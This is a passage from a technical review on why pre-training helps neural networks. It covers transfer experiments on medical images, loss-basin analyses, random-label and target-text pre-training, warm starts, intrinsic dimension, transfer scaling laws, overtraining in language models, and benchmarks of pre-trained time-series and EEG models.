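With 10,000 images, pre-training added 1.5 points, and the scale of the weights alone accounted for 1.1 of them. With more images, pre-training added little. An earlier, similar test on MNIST, which drew new weights from the histograms of the pre-trained ones, recovered at most a fifth of the gain.

The scaled random weights also sped up training on the retinal images and on four of the five chest conditions. Shuffling the pre-trained weights within the network gave about the same speed, so the exact shape of their distribution hardly mattered.

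This benefit may depend more on the training settings than on pre-training. Raghu and colleagues used standard settings for every network and did not tune them to each task. A step of a given size changes small weights proportionally more than large ones, so a better weight scale can make up for a badly chosen step size. Tuning the step size for the ordinary random start would show how much of the 1.1-point benefit remains.

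Network size mattered too. With 5,000 retinal images, pre-training raised the ResNet-50's score from 92.2% to 94.6%, but two simpler networks with about a third as many weights gained only 0.3 and 0.1 points. If pre-training acts as a regulariser, larger networks should gain more from it. Both simpler networks scored 93.6% when trained from scratch, 1.4 points above the ResNet-50, so switching to a smaller network gave more than half the improvement that pre-training gave the ResNet-50.

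### Transplanting some of the layers

Raghu and colleagues also copied the pre-trained weights into only the lowest layers of a ResNet-50 and gave the rest random weights. They counted the training steps each network needed to reach an AUC of 91%. Copying the first layer saved the most steps, and copying each further group of layers saved fewer.

The first layer of an image network typically learns Gabor filters, which are small striped patches that respond to edges at a particular angle and width. A formula can produce these filters without any training. When the researchers filled the first layer with computed Gabor filters, the network learned as fast as it did with a first layer pre-trained on a million photographs.

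But speed and accuracy depended on different layers. With 5,000 images, the pre-trained first layer raised the AUC from 92.2% to 92.9%, less than a third of the gain from copying every layer. Another test kept the pre-trained weights in roughly the lower half of the network, halved the number of channels in the upper half, and started that half from random weights. This network matched full pre-training in speed and accuracy, so the features that mattered were above the first layer but not near the top.

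Retinal photographs look very different from ImageNet images, which may be why the top layers were not needed. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) found in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that transferring almost any number of layers from a network trained on ImageNet could improve generalisation, and that the improvement persisted after fine-tuning.

*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) argues that pre-training helps through feature reuse, partly because pre-trained weights stayed close to their starting values during fine-tuning. They stayed closest where pre-training helped most, and with more data, adaptation began in lower layers. These results are consistent with feature reuse, but the same pattern would appear if the pre-trained starting point acted as a regulariser by keeping the weights near it. Another reason for caution is that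 Raghu and colleagues found that the lowest layers of their large networks barely changed even when training started from random weights, which contain no features to reuse.

### Scrambling the images

If pre-training helps by supplying visual features, it should stop helping when the images no longer contain anything those features can detect. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested this by cutting the target images into square blocks and shuffling the blocks. Large blocks keep parts of objects intact, while single-pixel blocks preserve only the collection of pixel values. They pre-trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then fine-tuned it on 50,000 images from each of several sources, including photographs, clip art and quick hand drawings of the same 345 kinds of object.

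On the unscrambled clip art, the pre-trained network reached 74.3% accuracy and the one trained from scratch reached 57.9%. As the blocks shrank, the relative advantage of pre-training fell for clip art and photographs, as expected if pre-training helps by supplying visual features. It did not fall for the hand drawings, so something other than visual features must have been helping there.

Training speed followed a different pattern. As the blocks shrank, the networks trained from scratch learned far more slowly, while the pre-trained ones kept most of their speed. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute this to low-level statistics of the images, such as the distribution of pixel values, which shuffling preserves. The scale of the pre-trained weights could also explain it, since that stays the same however the images are shuffled. Repeating the experiment with random weights that match the pre-trained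 ones only in scale would distinguish the two explanations.

Fine-tuning from different pre-training checkpoints showed that the gain in speed levelled off after about 10 epochs of pre-training, while final accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about epoch 60. A network therefore acquires the properties that speed up fine-tuning well before it acquires all those that improve final accuracy.

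### Do fine-tuned networks share a basin?

Erhan and colleagues had only indirect evidence that pre-training confines fine-tuning to one basin. Neyshabur and colleagues used a more direct test. They took two trained networks with weights θ and θ′ and measured the performance of the networks on the straight line between them:

θ_λ = (1 − λ)θ + λθ′, for λ from 0 to 1

At λ = 0.5, for example, every weight is the average of its values in the two solutions. If performance collapses somewhere along the line, a barrier separates the solutions. Otherwise, they lie in the same basin, meaning a connected region of low loss. This is looser than a basin of attraction, in which both runs would have to end at the same minimum.

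Two networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights had no barrier between them, and some averages of their weights did slightly better than either network. There was a clear barrier between two networks trained from scratch, and it was only slightly smaller when both started from identical random weights, so a shared starting point is not enough to remove it. On clip art, the final weights of the two pre-trained networks were 178 apart, compared with 822 for the two trained from scratch.

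The networks' mistakes are weaker evidence that pre-training leads to similar solutions. Two fine-tuned networks disagreed on fewer clip-art images than two trained from scratch, but they also made fewer mistakes overall. By the counts in the paper, the fine-tuned networks shared about 84% of their mistakes, compared with about 87% for the networks trained from scratch.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how easily training can be knocked into a different basin. They copied a network, added a small amount of noise to one copy's weights, and trained both on the same batches in the same order, which removed every other source of randomness. They then measured the barrier, the largest rise in training loss along the line between the two results, relative to a straight line between their losses:

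barrier = max over α of [ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)]

At the start of training from random weights, changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier. Perturbations of the same sizes produced much lower barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable from the start of training, unless they had been pre-trained only very briefly.

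These results support part of Erhan and colleagues' explanation. The beginning of training has an outsized influence even in modern networks, and pre-training gets the network past that sensitive period before it is trained on the first labelled example. This would also explain why the first labelled examples had less influence on their pre-trained networks.

However, longer pre-training did not always increase stability. The checkpoint of the language model BERT with the most pre-training had the largest barriers on two of the five fine-tuning tasks.

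The fact that pre-trained networks share a basin also shows only that pre-training restricts where training ends, not that it improves the result. On chest X-rays, Neyshabur and colleagues found that the pre-trained networks finished with a better AUC than those trained from scratch but also a higher test loss, so whether pre-training helped depended on the measure.

### Training on random labels

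When a network is pre-trained on random labels, it sees real images, but the labels carry no information about them. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels, then fine-tuned them on different CIFAR-10 photographs. The first stage makes the weights larger, so the researchers scaled them back to their original size before fine-tuning. In most of their experiments, the pre-trained networks still learned faster than networks trained from scratch.

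Maennel and colleagues traced much of this to the first layer. Small patches of a photograph vary more in some directions than in others. Brightness may change a lot from patch to patch, while fine checkerboard patterns are rare. The covariance matrix of the patches, Σ_x, describes these directions and how much the patches vary along each. Maennel and colleagues prove that, after training on random labels, the covariance matrix of the first-layer weights, Σ_w, has the same principal directions. The proof assumes that the inputs are normally distributed and that the starting weights are distributed equally in all directions. Random labels don't single out any direction either, so any difference between directions in the trained weights must come from the inputs.

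To test whether this alignment explains the speed-up, they replaced the trained filters with random ones drawn with the same covariance. In a small convolutional network, the new filters reproduced almost all of the speed-up. Unlike the redraw on MNIST, this one preserves how weights within a filter vary together, as well as their scale.

The researchers then built similar starting weights for three convolutional layers directly from the images, without pre-training. After 1,000 steps on real labels, the network starting from these weights reached 68% training accuracy and 56% test accuracy, compared with 58% and 53% from ordinary random weights. The constructed weights mainly helped the network fit its training data, which is closer to an optimisation effect than to regularisation.

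With a different starting scale and number of random classes, pre-training on random labels instead slowed later learning, because many units in the upper layers stopped responding to any image. This effect was weaker in wider networks. In the paper's opening example, random-label pre-training lowered final test accuracy on real labels, whether it had sped up training or slowed it. Liu and colleagues had seen a much larger drop after training on random labels. The benefit of random labels is therefore mostly faster training, and Pu and colleagues did not find that benefit in their time-series experiments.

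### Training on the output of random programs

In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) pre-trained a transformer without any real data. He fed random characters through recurrent networks with random weights, and fed some of the output through further random networks. The strings this produced are meaningless, but they contain regularities, such as characters that recur. He then trained the transformer to predict the next character in about 20 million of these strings.

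Bloem fine-tuned the transformer on Wikipedia text or Linux source code and compared it with the same network trained from scratch. Bloem reports that both reached a similar optimum, but the pre-trained network got there about a million training strings sooner. With a larger step size, they converged to exactly the same value, although both runs were occasionally unstable. By the definitions used here, pre-training only saved time. Pre-training took 20 million strings, so the network would have to be reused on about 20 such tasks to save as many strings as it had used.

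The paper's claim of better generalisation is that the pre-trained network largely kept its ability to predict other kinds of data while it learned Wikipedia or Linux code. That could be useful, but it is not the same as lower test error on the task of interest.

### Pre-training on the target text alone

Unlike with random labels and artificial strings, a network pre-trained on the target data can learn relevant features without outside information. In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) pre-trained language networks on only the text of the training set they later used for fine-tuning. Their main network was ELECTRA-small, which has 14 million weights. In its pre-training task, one part of the network fills in missing words and another part predicts which of those words are correct.

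They compared this with training from scratch and with a standard ELECTRA model pre-trained on Wikipedia and books. The table gives accuracy on six of their ten datasets, measured on the validation set for the second and third and on the test set for the rest.

| Dataset and task | From scratch | Pre-trained on the target text | Pre-trained on Wikipedia and books |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News: topic of a news item | 91.8% | 94.3% | 93.7% |
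| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 82.9% | 90.7% | 90.3% |
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 65.5% | 78.4% | 82.3% |
| PAWS: are two sentences paraphrases? | 50.0% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Discovery: which phrase links two sentences? | 17.0% | 22.4% | 24.6% |
| Amazon: is a review positive? | 93.9% | 96.3% | 96.1% |

Pre-training on the target text improved the results on all ten datasets and beat standard pre-training on seven, although the standard network had seen roughly 10 to 500 times as much text. On average, its gain over training from scratch was 104% of the gain from standard pre-training. Standard pre-training was clearly better on harder tasks. On SQuAD, which requires finding the answer to a question in a passage, the score was 15.8 without pre-training, 63.0 with pre-training on the target text and 76.0 with pre-training on Wikipedia and books.

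Pre-training used no outside text, so the gains must come from the pre-training task and the starting point it produces. This does not show that pre-training acts as a regulariser. The network trained from scratch did no better than chance on PAWS, which has two possible answers. It may have failed to fit the training data, which would point to an optimisation effect, or it may have memorised the examples without learning a general rule. The test scores are consistent with both explanations, but comparing training losses would distinguish them.

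Krishna and colleagues also split four datasets into random halves, pre-trained a model on one half, and fine-tuned it on either the same half or the other. Using the same half twice brought no consistent benefit, so pre-training does not work by showing the network the fine-tuning examples in advance. On QQP, accuracy was about 84.5% after pre-training on one half and 88.6% after pre-training on the other, whichever half was used for fine-tuning. Random halves of a large dataset should be nearly equivalent, so this difference suggests that results vary considerably between pre-training runs.

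The choice of starting weights can also distort comparisons between architectures. *Never Train from Scratch* (2023) argues that a fair comparison of networks for long sequences requires "data-driven priors", meaning starting points learned from data. Krishna and colleagues repeated their experiments with RoBERTa-base, which has 110 million weights. On MNLI, ELECTRA beat it by 33.7 points when both trained from scratch, but by only 3.3 after each had pre-trained on the target text. On the Amazon reviews, ELECTRA led by 4.8 points from scratch but trailed by 0.4 after pre-training.

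### Why text gained and time series did not

Pu and colleagues pre-trained on the target data in the same way and found no general benefit. Pre-training on the target text removed 31% of the errors on AG News and 39% on the Amazon reviews, while the best task for the univariate convolutional network removed only about 7%.

The amount of data is the most obvious candidate. The smallest text dataset contains 27 megabytes, whereas the average univariate time-series dataset has 473 training series. Krishna and colleagues found no clear link between the size of a dataset and the benefit of pre-training on it, but all ten of their datasets were large by the standards of the time-series archive. A direct test would be to cut a text dataset to about 500 examples and use them for both pre-training and fine-tuning. If the benefit disappeared, dataset size would explain much of the contrast between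 text and time series.

Text may also offer a more instructive pre-training task than time series. To fill in a missing word, a network often has to use grammar and meaning from the rest of the sentence. In a smooth time series, it can often fill a short gap by drawing a straight line between the neighbouring values, which teaches it little about what distinguishes the classes. Masking longer stretches would make this less effective. If this explanation is right, pre-training should help most on series where the network predicts the missing values much better than a straight line does.

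Alternatively, the language networks may have had more room to improve because training from scratch went so badly. ELECTRA learned nothing useful on PAWS, and RoBERTa scored 31.8% on MNLI, below the 33% expected from guessing. Most of the time-series networks already fitted their training data closely. But the time-series transformer fitted its data poorly and still showed no reliable gain from pre-training, which counts against this explanation. Tuning the language networks' from-scratch training more carefully would show how much of the benefit came from fixing failed optimisation.

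### A related start that makes the result worse

Pre-training on the target data can also reduce accuracy if it uses the labels. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2020), Ash and Adams studied networks that continue training from their existing weights when new data arrive, which is called a warm start. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on half of a dataset until it converged, then on the whole dataset. They compared it with a network trained on the whole dataset from random weights. The table gives validation accuracy with the Adam optimiser for the ResNet and for logistic regression, a model with no hidden layers.

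| Dataset | ResNet, random start | ResNet, warm start | Logistic regression, random start | Logistic regression, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% | 33.8% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% | 10.2% | 9.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6% | 93.5% | 22.4% | 22.2% |

In the paper's main CIFAR-10 illustration, the warm-started ResNet fitted the training data as well as the one trained from scratch but generalised worse. Poor optimisation therefore does not explain its lower accuracy, and the warm start had the opposite effect of a regulariser. Warm-starting made no significant difference in logistic regression, whose loss surface has a single valley.

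These results are hard to explain if pre-training helps simply by supplying useful features. The warm start had learned to recognise the same classes in the same kind of image, so its features were highly relevant. Yet a few epochs of training on the first half of the data were enough to harm generalisation. Weight penalties reduced the gap but did not remove it. Some combinations of step size and batch size removed it, but those runs took about as long as training from scratch and ended with weights that bore little relation to the warm start.

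Ash and Adams found a simpler remedy. Before training on the enlarged dataset, they multiplied every weight by a number below 1 and added a little noise. In a test where the data arrived 1,000 images at a time, a network whose weights were multiplied by 0.6 matched the accuracy of one trained from scratch and trained much faster. They argue that new images normally dominate the gradient, because a converged network has almost no loss on the images it has already trained on, and that shrinking the weights restores the balance. It makes the network's predictions less confident, which raises the loss on the old images while largely preserving what the network has learned.

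They then pre-trained on one dataset and fine-tuned on increasing fractions of another. Pre-training often helped when the second dataset was small and reduced accuracy when it was large, and for some pairs of dissimilar datasets it never helped. Zoph and colleagues saw the same reversal on COCO.

Erhan and colleagues' account could explain the harm. If early examples determine the basin, a warm start settles it using only half of the data, when the whole dataset would have led to a better one. The gap did grow when the first portion of the data was smaller, as this explanation predicts. The labels could also be the cause, because the language networks gained from early training on their own data without labels. Pre-training the ResNet on the same half of CIFAR-10 without labels would test the two explanations, since accuracy should still fall if the restricted choice of early examples caused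 the harm, but not if the labels did.

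## Does the regulariser account fit large language models?

Most of the experiments so far compared a pre-trained network with the same network trained from scratch. We learn little from this comparison for large language models, because the network trained from scratch usually fails. Even RoBERTa-base, which is small by today's standards, did no better than guessing on MNLI without pre-training.

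Pre-training supplies nearly all of a language model's data. Meta's Llama-3-8B trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), while a fine-tuning set may contain only thousands of examples. Pre-training also supplies most of the model's abilities. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with a billion weights each to follow instructions, and all four got worse at a set of six general tasks.

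Pre-training a large language model typically involves about one pass over the data. Nearly every example is therefore new, as on InfiniteMNIST, so there is little overfitting to prevent. This means early-stopping, final-epoch and peak accuracy are relevant mainly to fine-tuning, which may reuse a small dataset for several epochs. Researchers now mostly compare one pre-trained starting point with another, which can show how pre-training affects fine-tuning but not how much it helps overall.

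### BERT and the same network from scratch

BERT, released in 2018, was still small enough for the older comparison between pre-trained and randomly initialised networks. In *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT-large, which has 345 million weights, on four text classification datasets. They also trained the same network from random weights, for 8 or 16 epochs rather than the 3 to 5 used for fine-tuning.

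The from-scratch runs converged more slowly and tended to finish with a higher training loss, which is an optimisation effect. But Hao and colleagues also write that training from scratch can reach a comparable training loss and still do poorly on new examples, as expected if pre-training acts strictly as a regulariser. Both may be true on different datasets. The first finding is less secure because the from-scratch runs kept most of the settings recommended for fine-tuning, which may not suit random weights.

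The evidence on overfitting is clearer. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model for five epochs on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset with only about 3,700 training examples, then continued for another twenty. Accuracy on held-out examples stayed about the same over the extra epochs. They attribute this to wide minima, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Their plots show wider minima after pre-training, but each plot covers only two directions in a space of 345 million weights, and the link between width and generalisation is disputed.

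However, starting from pre-trained weights did not always lead to a good minimum. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) examined runs that had failed on three small datasets.

In the failed runs, gradient descent settled in a valley with high training loss, so the paper treats the failures mainly as an optimisation problem. Pre-training therefore narrows down where fine-tuning ends without fully determining it.

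### Fine-tuning in a few hundred dimensions

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how much freedom fine-tuning needs. Instead of adjusting all D weights of a model, they adjusted d numbers, z, and let a fixed random projection P spread these across the whole network:

θ = θ₀ + P(z)

Here θ₀ is the vector of pre-trained weights, and training starts at z = 0. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that gives a satisfactory solution, which Aghajanyan and colleagues define as one that reaches 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, for instance, the target is 76.5%.

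The table gives their estimates for MRPC and for QQP, which has about 363,000 question pairs. The estimates come from a version of the method that also learns a scale for each layer.

| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-large has hundreds of millions of weights, but 207 numbers were enough for MRPC. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pre-trained a RoBERTa-base and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks every 10,000 updates. It fell steadily as pre-training continued, although pre-training did not include those tasks. Checkpoints with a lower intrinsic dimension had higher accuracy on held-out examples and a smaller gap between training and held-out accuracy.

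A low intrinsic dimension matters for generalisation because it makes the fine-tuned model cheap to describe. Anyone who already has the pre-trained weights needs only the d numbers and the random seed for P, which for MRPC comes to less than a kilobyte. So short a description has little room to memorise individual examples. The resulting bound, for m training examples, is

test error ≤ training error + O(√(d/m))

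For RoBERTa-large on MRPC, the last term is √(207/3,700) ≈ 0.24, ignoring the constant hidden in the O. Replacing d with the number of weights, 300 million, would give about 285, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

This is the closest the language-model literature comes to a formal version of the regulariser account, but the bound covers only models trained through the projection. Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had shown that ordinary fine-tuning is confined to so few dimensions. The low values show that good solutions are easy to find near the pre-trained weights, as they would be if the model had already learned most of what the task requires during pre-training, so the result fits the features account equally well. The 90% criterion is also lenient, since the 8.5 points lost in the example exceed many of the gains from pre-training in image recognition.

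### Pre-training measured in fine-tuning data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, expressed the value of pre-training as an amount of data. They pre-trained transformers of many sizes on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and trained the same networks on Python alone. The effective data transferred, D_T, is the extra Python that a from-scratch network would have needed to match the pre-trained one's test loss. When Python was scarce, it followed

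D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of weights, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The last column of the table applies the formula to a network with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python.

| Pre-training data | k | α | β | D_T in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 142 million characters |
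| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 | 546 million characters |

Pre-training on text was therefore worth about 475 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues report a measured ratio of roughly 1,000 for this case, about twice what the fitted formula gives. With ten times as much Python, the formula gives a ratio of only 72, because D_T grows much more slowly than D_F.

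Larger networks gained more from pre-training. With a fixed amount of Python training data, networks trained from scratch eventually stopped improving as they were made larger, while pre-trained networks kept improving. Both the regulariser account and the features account predict this.

The effect of the pre-training data separates the two accounts better. In the example, replacing half of the text with code nearly quadrupled D_T. If pre-training were only a general-purpose constraint, there would be no reason to expect this. Hernandez and colleagues also tested whether stray Python in the English text explained the transfer. They added a small amount of Python to the text, about as much as would account for the transfer if stray code were the cause. The effective data should then have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold, so they conclude that most of the original effect came from the text itself.

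Still, D_T doesn't explain how pre-training helps, because any method that lowers test loss, including weight decay, can be measured by the amount of extra data that would lower it equally. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) extends the approach to varying amounts of pre-training and estimates the "transfer gap", the most that pre-training could contribute with unlimited pre-training data.

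Pre-training could also do harm. With more than 100 million characters of Python, networks with a million weights did better when trained from scratch. Small pre-trained networks failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that a from-scratch network needs to get within 1% of its best possible loss. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, and suggest thinking of the pre-trained weights as a particularly bad starting point. They did not check whether better fine-tuning settings would fix it. As on the full COCO dataset, the starting point had a lasting but harmful effect. Pre-training harmed small networks, as it had on MNIST.

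### When more pre-training makes fine-tuning worse

Ossification occurred when fine-tuning data were abundant. Springer and colleagues found a different harm, caused by extending pre-training. They took checkpoints from different points in the pre-training of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions, tuning the step size separately for every checkpoint.

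Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints were always better. After fine-tuning on the Anthropic-HH dataset, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. It did not appear in OLMo models with 7 billion weights pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

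To find the cause, they pre-trained much smaller models and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. They explain this with a two-layer linear network that learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. If the network has p inputs and the noise has variance γ², learning a pattern of strength σ changes the loss after the noise by at least

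(2pγ² − σ)σ

Suppose 2pγ² = 0.5. Learning a pattern of strength 2 can then lower the loss by as much as 3, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by at least 0.06. Late in pre-training, only weak patterns are left to learn. Each one makes the model more fragile, and once something disturbs the weights, that fragility raises the loss by more than learning the pattern lowered it.

Rofin and colleagues trace the fragility to the step size in pre-training, which usually shrinks towards the end. Smaller steps let the weights settle in valleys with higher sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. On a bowl-shaped loss (s/2)w², where s is the sharpness, a step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηs, so training is stable only if s is below 2/η. In a sharper valley, a fine-tuning step of normal size changes the model more. In SmolLM3-3B, whose step size stayed constant for most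 of pre-training, forgetting during fine-tuning jumped when the step size began to fall.

Rofin and colleagues accept that this evidence is correlational. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) instead varied the step size deliberately. They pre-trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights, either shrinking the step size or keeping it constant after a warm-up, and searched for the best fine-tuning step size for each.

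| Constant step size, compared with the best shrinking schedule | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training validation loss | +0.071 | +0.127 |
| Average task score before fine-tuning | −1.7 | −0.8 |
| Average task score after fine-tuning | +0.3 | +1.1 |

The models that were worse before fine-tuning were slightly better after it. Step size may not be the whole explanation. In Springer and colleagues' small models, the step size always shrank to zero, and sensitivity still rose with the number of tokens. But longer runs also made more updates at small step sizes, so the effects of step size and token count remain hard to separate.

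Rofin and colleagues' experiments also support part of the regulariser account. They compared fine-tuning runs at the same training loss, much as Erhan and colleagues had done. Runs with smaller steps kept more of the model's general abilities, and their internal features stayed closer to the pre-trained ones. This resembles the effect of a penalty on distance from the starting point, but the comparison covers only abilities the model already had. Rofin and colleagues do not report how well the runs generalised on the fine-tuning task. Springer and colleagues found that steps small enough to protect old abilities can leave the new task poorly learned.

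Longer pre-training does not always make a model worse after fine-tuning. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) fine-tuned models on the Anthropic-HH dataset and found that longer pre-training steadily lowered test loss on that dataset, while loss on a different chat dataset levelled off or rose slightly. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned models on puzzles that require a sequence of moves and found that, at any given size, models with stronger pre-training did consistently better.

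### Which checkpoint to fine-tune

Generalisation after fine-tuning can also depend on exactly when pre-training stops. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (May 2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues tested hundreds of OLMo3 checkpoints on questions with a misleading shortcut. In one test, the answers to a series of sums run 1, 2, 3, and the model must work out the next sum instead of continuing the count. Accuracy on ordinary tests changed smoothly, but on this one the version with 32 billion weights scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

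Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned a checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens, which had done well on such tests, and one from 4.9 trillion, which had done badly. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint was much better at GPQA, a set of science questions. After general fine-tuning that included safety examples, it was also less likely to continue a harmful answer that someone else had begun. It even outperformed the final checkpoint, although further pre-training improved results on tasks like those used in fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues picked the two checkpoints for their contrast, so the size of the difference is not typical.

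Two starting points can also look equivalent after fine-tuning but respond differently to later training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pre-trained model and trained each on different data for the last 500 million tokens, at most 1% of the number it had already been trained on. After identical fine-tuning, the copies scored within about a point of each other on instruction following, refusals and general ability, but a further stage of identical training produced very different results. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) similarly found that a model's score immediately after learning a skill does not reliably predict how much of the skill survives later fine-tuning. A single accuracy figure after fine-tuning, whichever epoch it comes from, can therefore miss lasting effects of the starting point.

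### Less overfitting, or more knowledge?

The clearest case of regularisation in language models involves scarce data from a specialised field. Developers usually save such data for fine-tuning, where the model trains on them repeatedly and soon overfits. In 2026, researchers tried mixing them into pre-training as well, using a model with a billion weights, 200 billion tokens of pre-training and 300 million tokens of symbolic music. When music made up 5% of pre-training, the model went through the whole collection about 33 times before fine-tuning began. Even so, during fine-tuning it had a lower test loss, at the same training loss, than a model trained on the music only during fine-tuning.

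The advantage also grew with model size, so both results that Erhan and colleagues found most compelling reappear here. The likely reason is that the general text mixed with the music in each batch keeps the model from memorising the music. The effect was modest, lowering the best test loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. With only 3 million tokens of music, mixing them in throughout a long pre-training run repeated them so often that it could make the final result worse.

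The content of the pre-training data can matter far more. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) gave models the same intensive fine-tuning on worked solutions to reasoning problems. A model pre-trained without reasoning data then averaged 42.8% on mathematics and 35.8% on science, while the best model pre-trained with it averaged 64.7% and 53.7%. All the models started fine-tuning from pre-trained weights, so a general benefit of doing so cannot explain the difference.

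Pre-training therefore seems to help large language models mainly by transferring knowledge rather than by regularising. The regulariser account still describes fine-tuning, where pre-trained weights can limit overfitting to a small dataset and small steps can keep the model close to what it learned in pre-training. This protection depends on how pre-training ended, because shrinking the step size leaves the model in a sharper minimum, where the same fine-tuning does more damage.

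## Why do gains on one dataset or architecture fail to appear on another?

The benefit of pre-training is less predictable for sensor readings, bodily signals and molecules than for language. The same pre-trained network can help on one dataset and make no difference on another, and pre-training can have opposite effects on two networks applied to the same data. Researchers measured this in several 2026 benchmarks of foundation models, which are networks pre-trained on a large dataset and released for reuse. Each benchmark compares the released weights with a baseline of the same architecture.

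### Time series and muscle signals

Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim tested seven pre-trained models on the UEA archive, which has 30 multivariate time-series datasets, 26 or 27 of them usable for each model. They froze each network's weights and trained four simple classifiers on its outputs. As a baseline, they did the same with five versions of each network with random weights. The pre-trained weights gave higher accuracy in 127 of 183 comparisons and lower in 53, with an average gain of 2.58 percentage points.

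The average gain ranged from 1.43 to 5.19 points across models. Only the largest gain, NuTime's, stayed significant after Holm's correction, which raises p-values to account for the number of tests. MOMENT-Small gained on 21 of 26 datasets, but the correction raised its p-value from 0.011 to 0.066.

The choice of architecture affected accuracy more than pre-training did. Of the seven pre-trained models, NuTime gained the most from pre-training but was still the least accurate, at 62.6%. Another model, Mantis, scored 70.2% with random, untrained weights. ROCKET, which uses random filters and no pre-training, reached 75.4% on the 24 datasets that every method could handle, ahead of all seven pre-trained models.

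In *EMG-FM-Bench*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights instead. They used 19 datasets of electrical signals from muscles to compare nine pre-trained networks with the same networks trained from scratch. The task was usually to recognise a gesture or a type of leg movement. Pre-training gave higher accuracy in 106 of 171 comparisons, and the average gain was 3.3 points. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

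| Network | Pre-trained and frozen | Pre-trained and fine-tuned | From scratch | Gain after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2-Small | 28.1 | 54.3 | 38.2 | +16.1 |
| Chronos-2-Base | 29.4 | 56.5 | 40.4 | +16.0 |
| TimesFM | 29.4 | 37.9 | 31.6 | +6.3 |
| MOMENT-Small | 41.9 | 60.1 | 57.4 | +2.7 |
| UniTS | 26.2 | 40.2 | 37.9 | +2.3 |
| BRANT | 18.2 | 22.8 | 20.8 | +2.0 |
| PatchTST | 20.2 | 30.1 | 30.7 | −0.6 |
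| Lag-Llama | 21.6 | 38.0 | 42.6 | −4.6 |
| MOMENT-Base | 52.2 | 46.8 | 57.3 | −10.5 |

The average gain is positive only because of the two Chronos-2 networks; the other seven lose 0.3 points on average. The Chronos-2 gains also look less impressive given that the MOMENT networks reached 57% when trained from scratch, slightly more than either Chronos-2 network reached with pre-training.

### Brain recordings

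Results for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, seem to conflict. *Beyond Accuracy* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with training from scratch on five datasets, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on each class.

| Network | From scratch | Fine-tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainOmni | 47.5% | 71.5% | +24.0 |
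| NeuroRVQ | 60.9% | 79.6% | +18.7 |
| LaBraM | 58.0% | 72.6% | +14.6 |
| REVE | 68.0% | 78.8% | +10.8 |
| CBraMod | 73.0% | 74.2% | +1.2 |
| BIOT | 54.8% | 54.0% | −0.8 |

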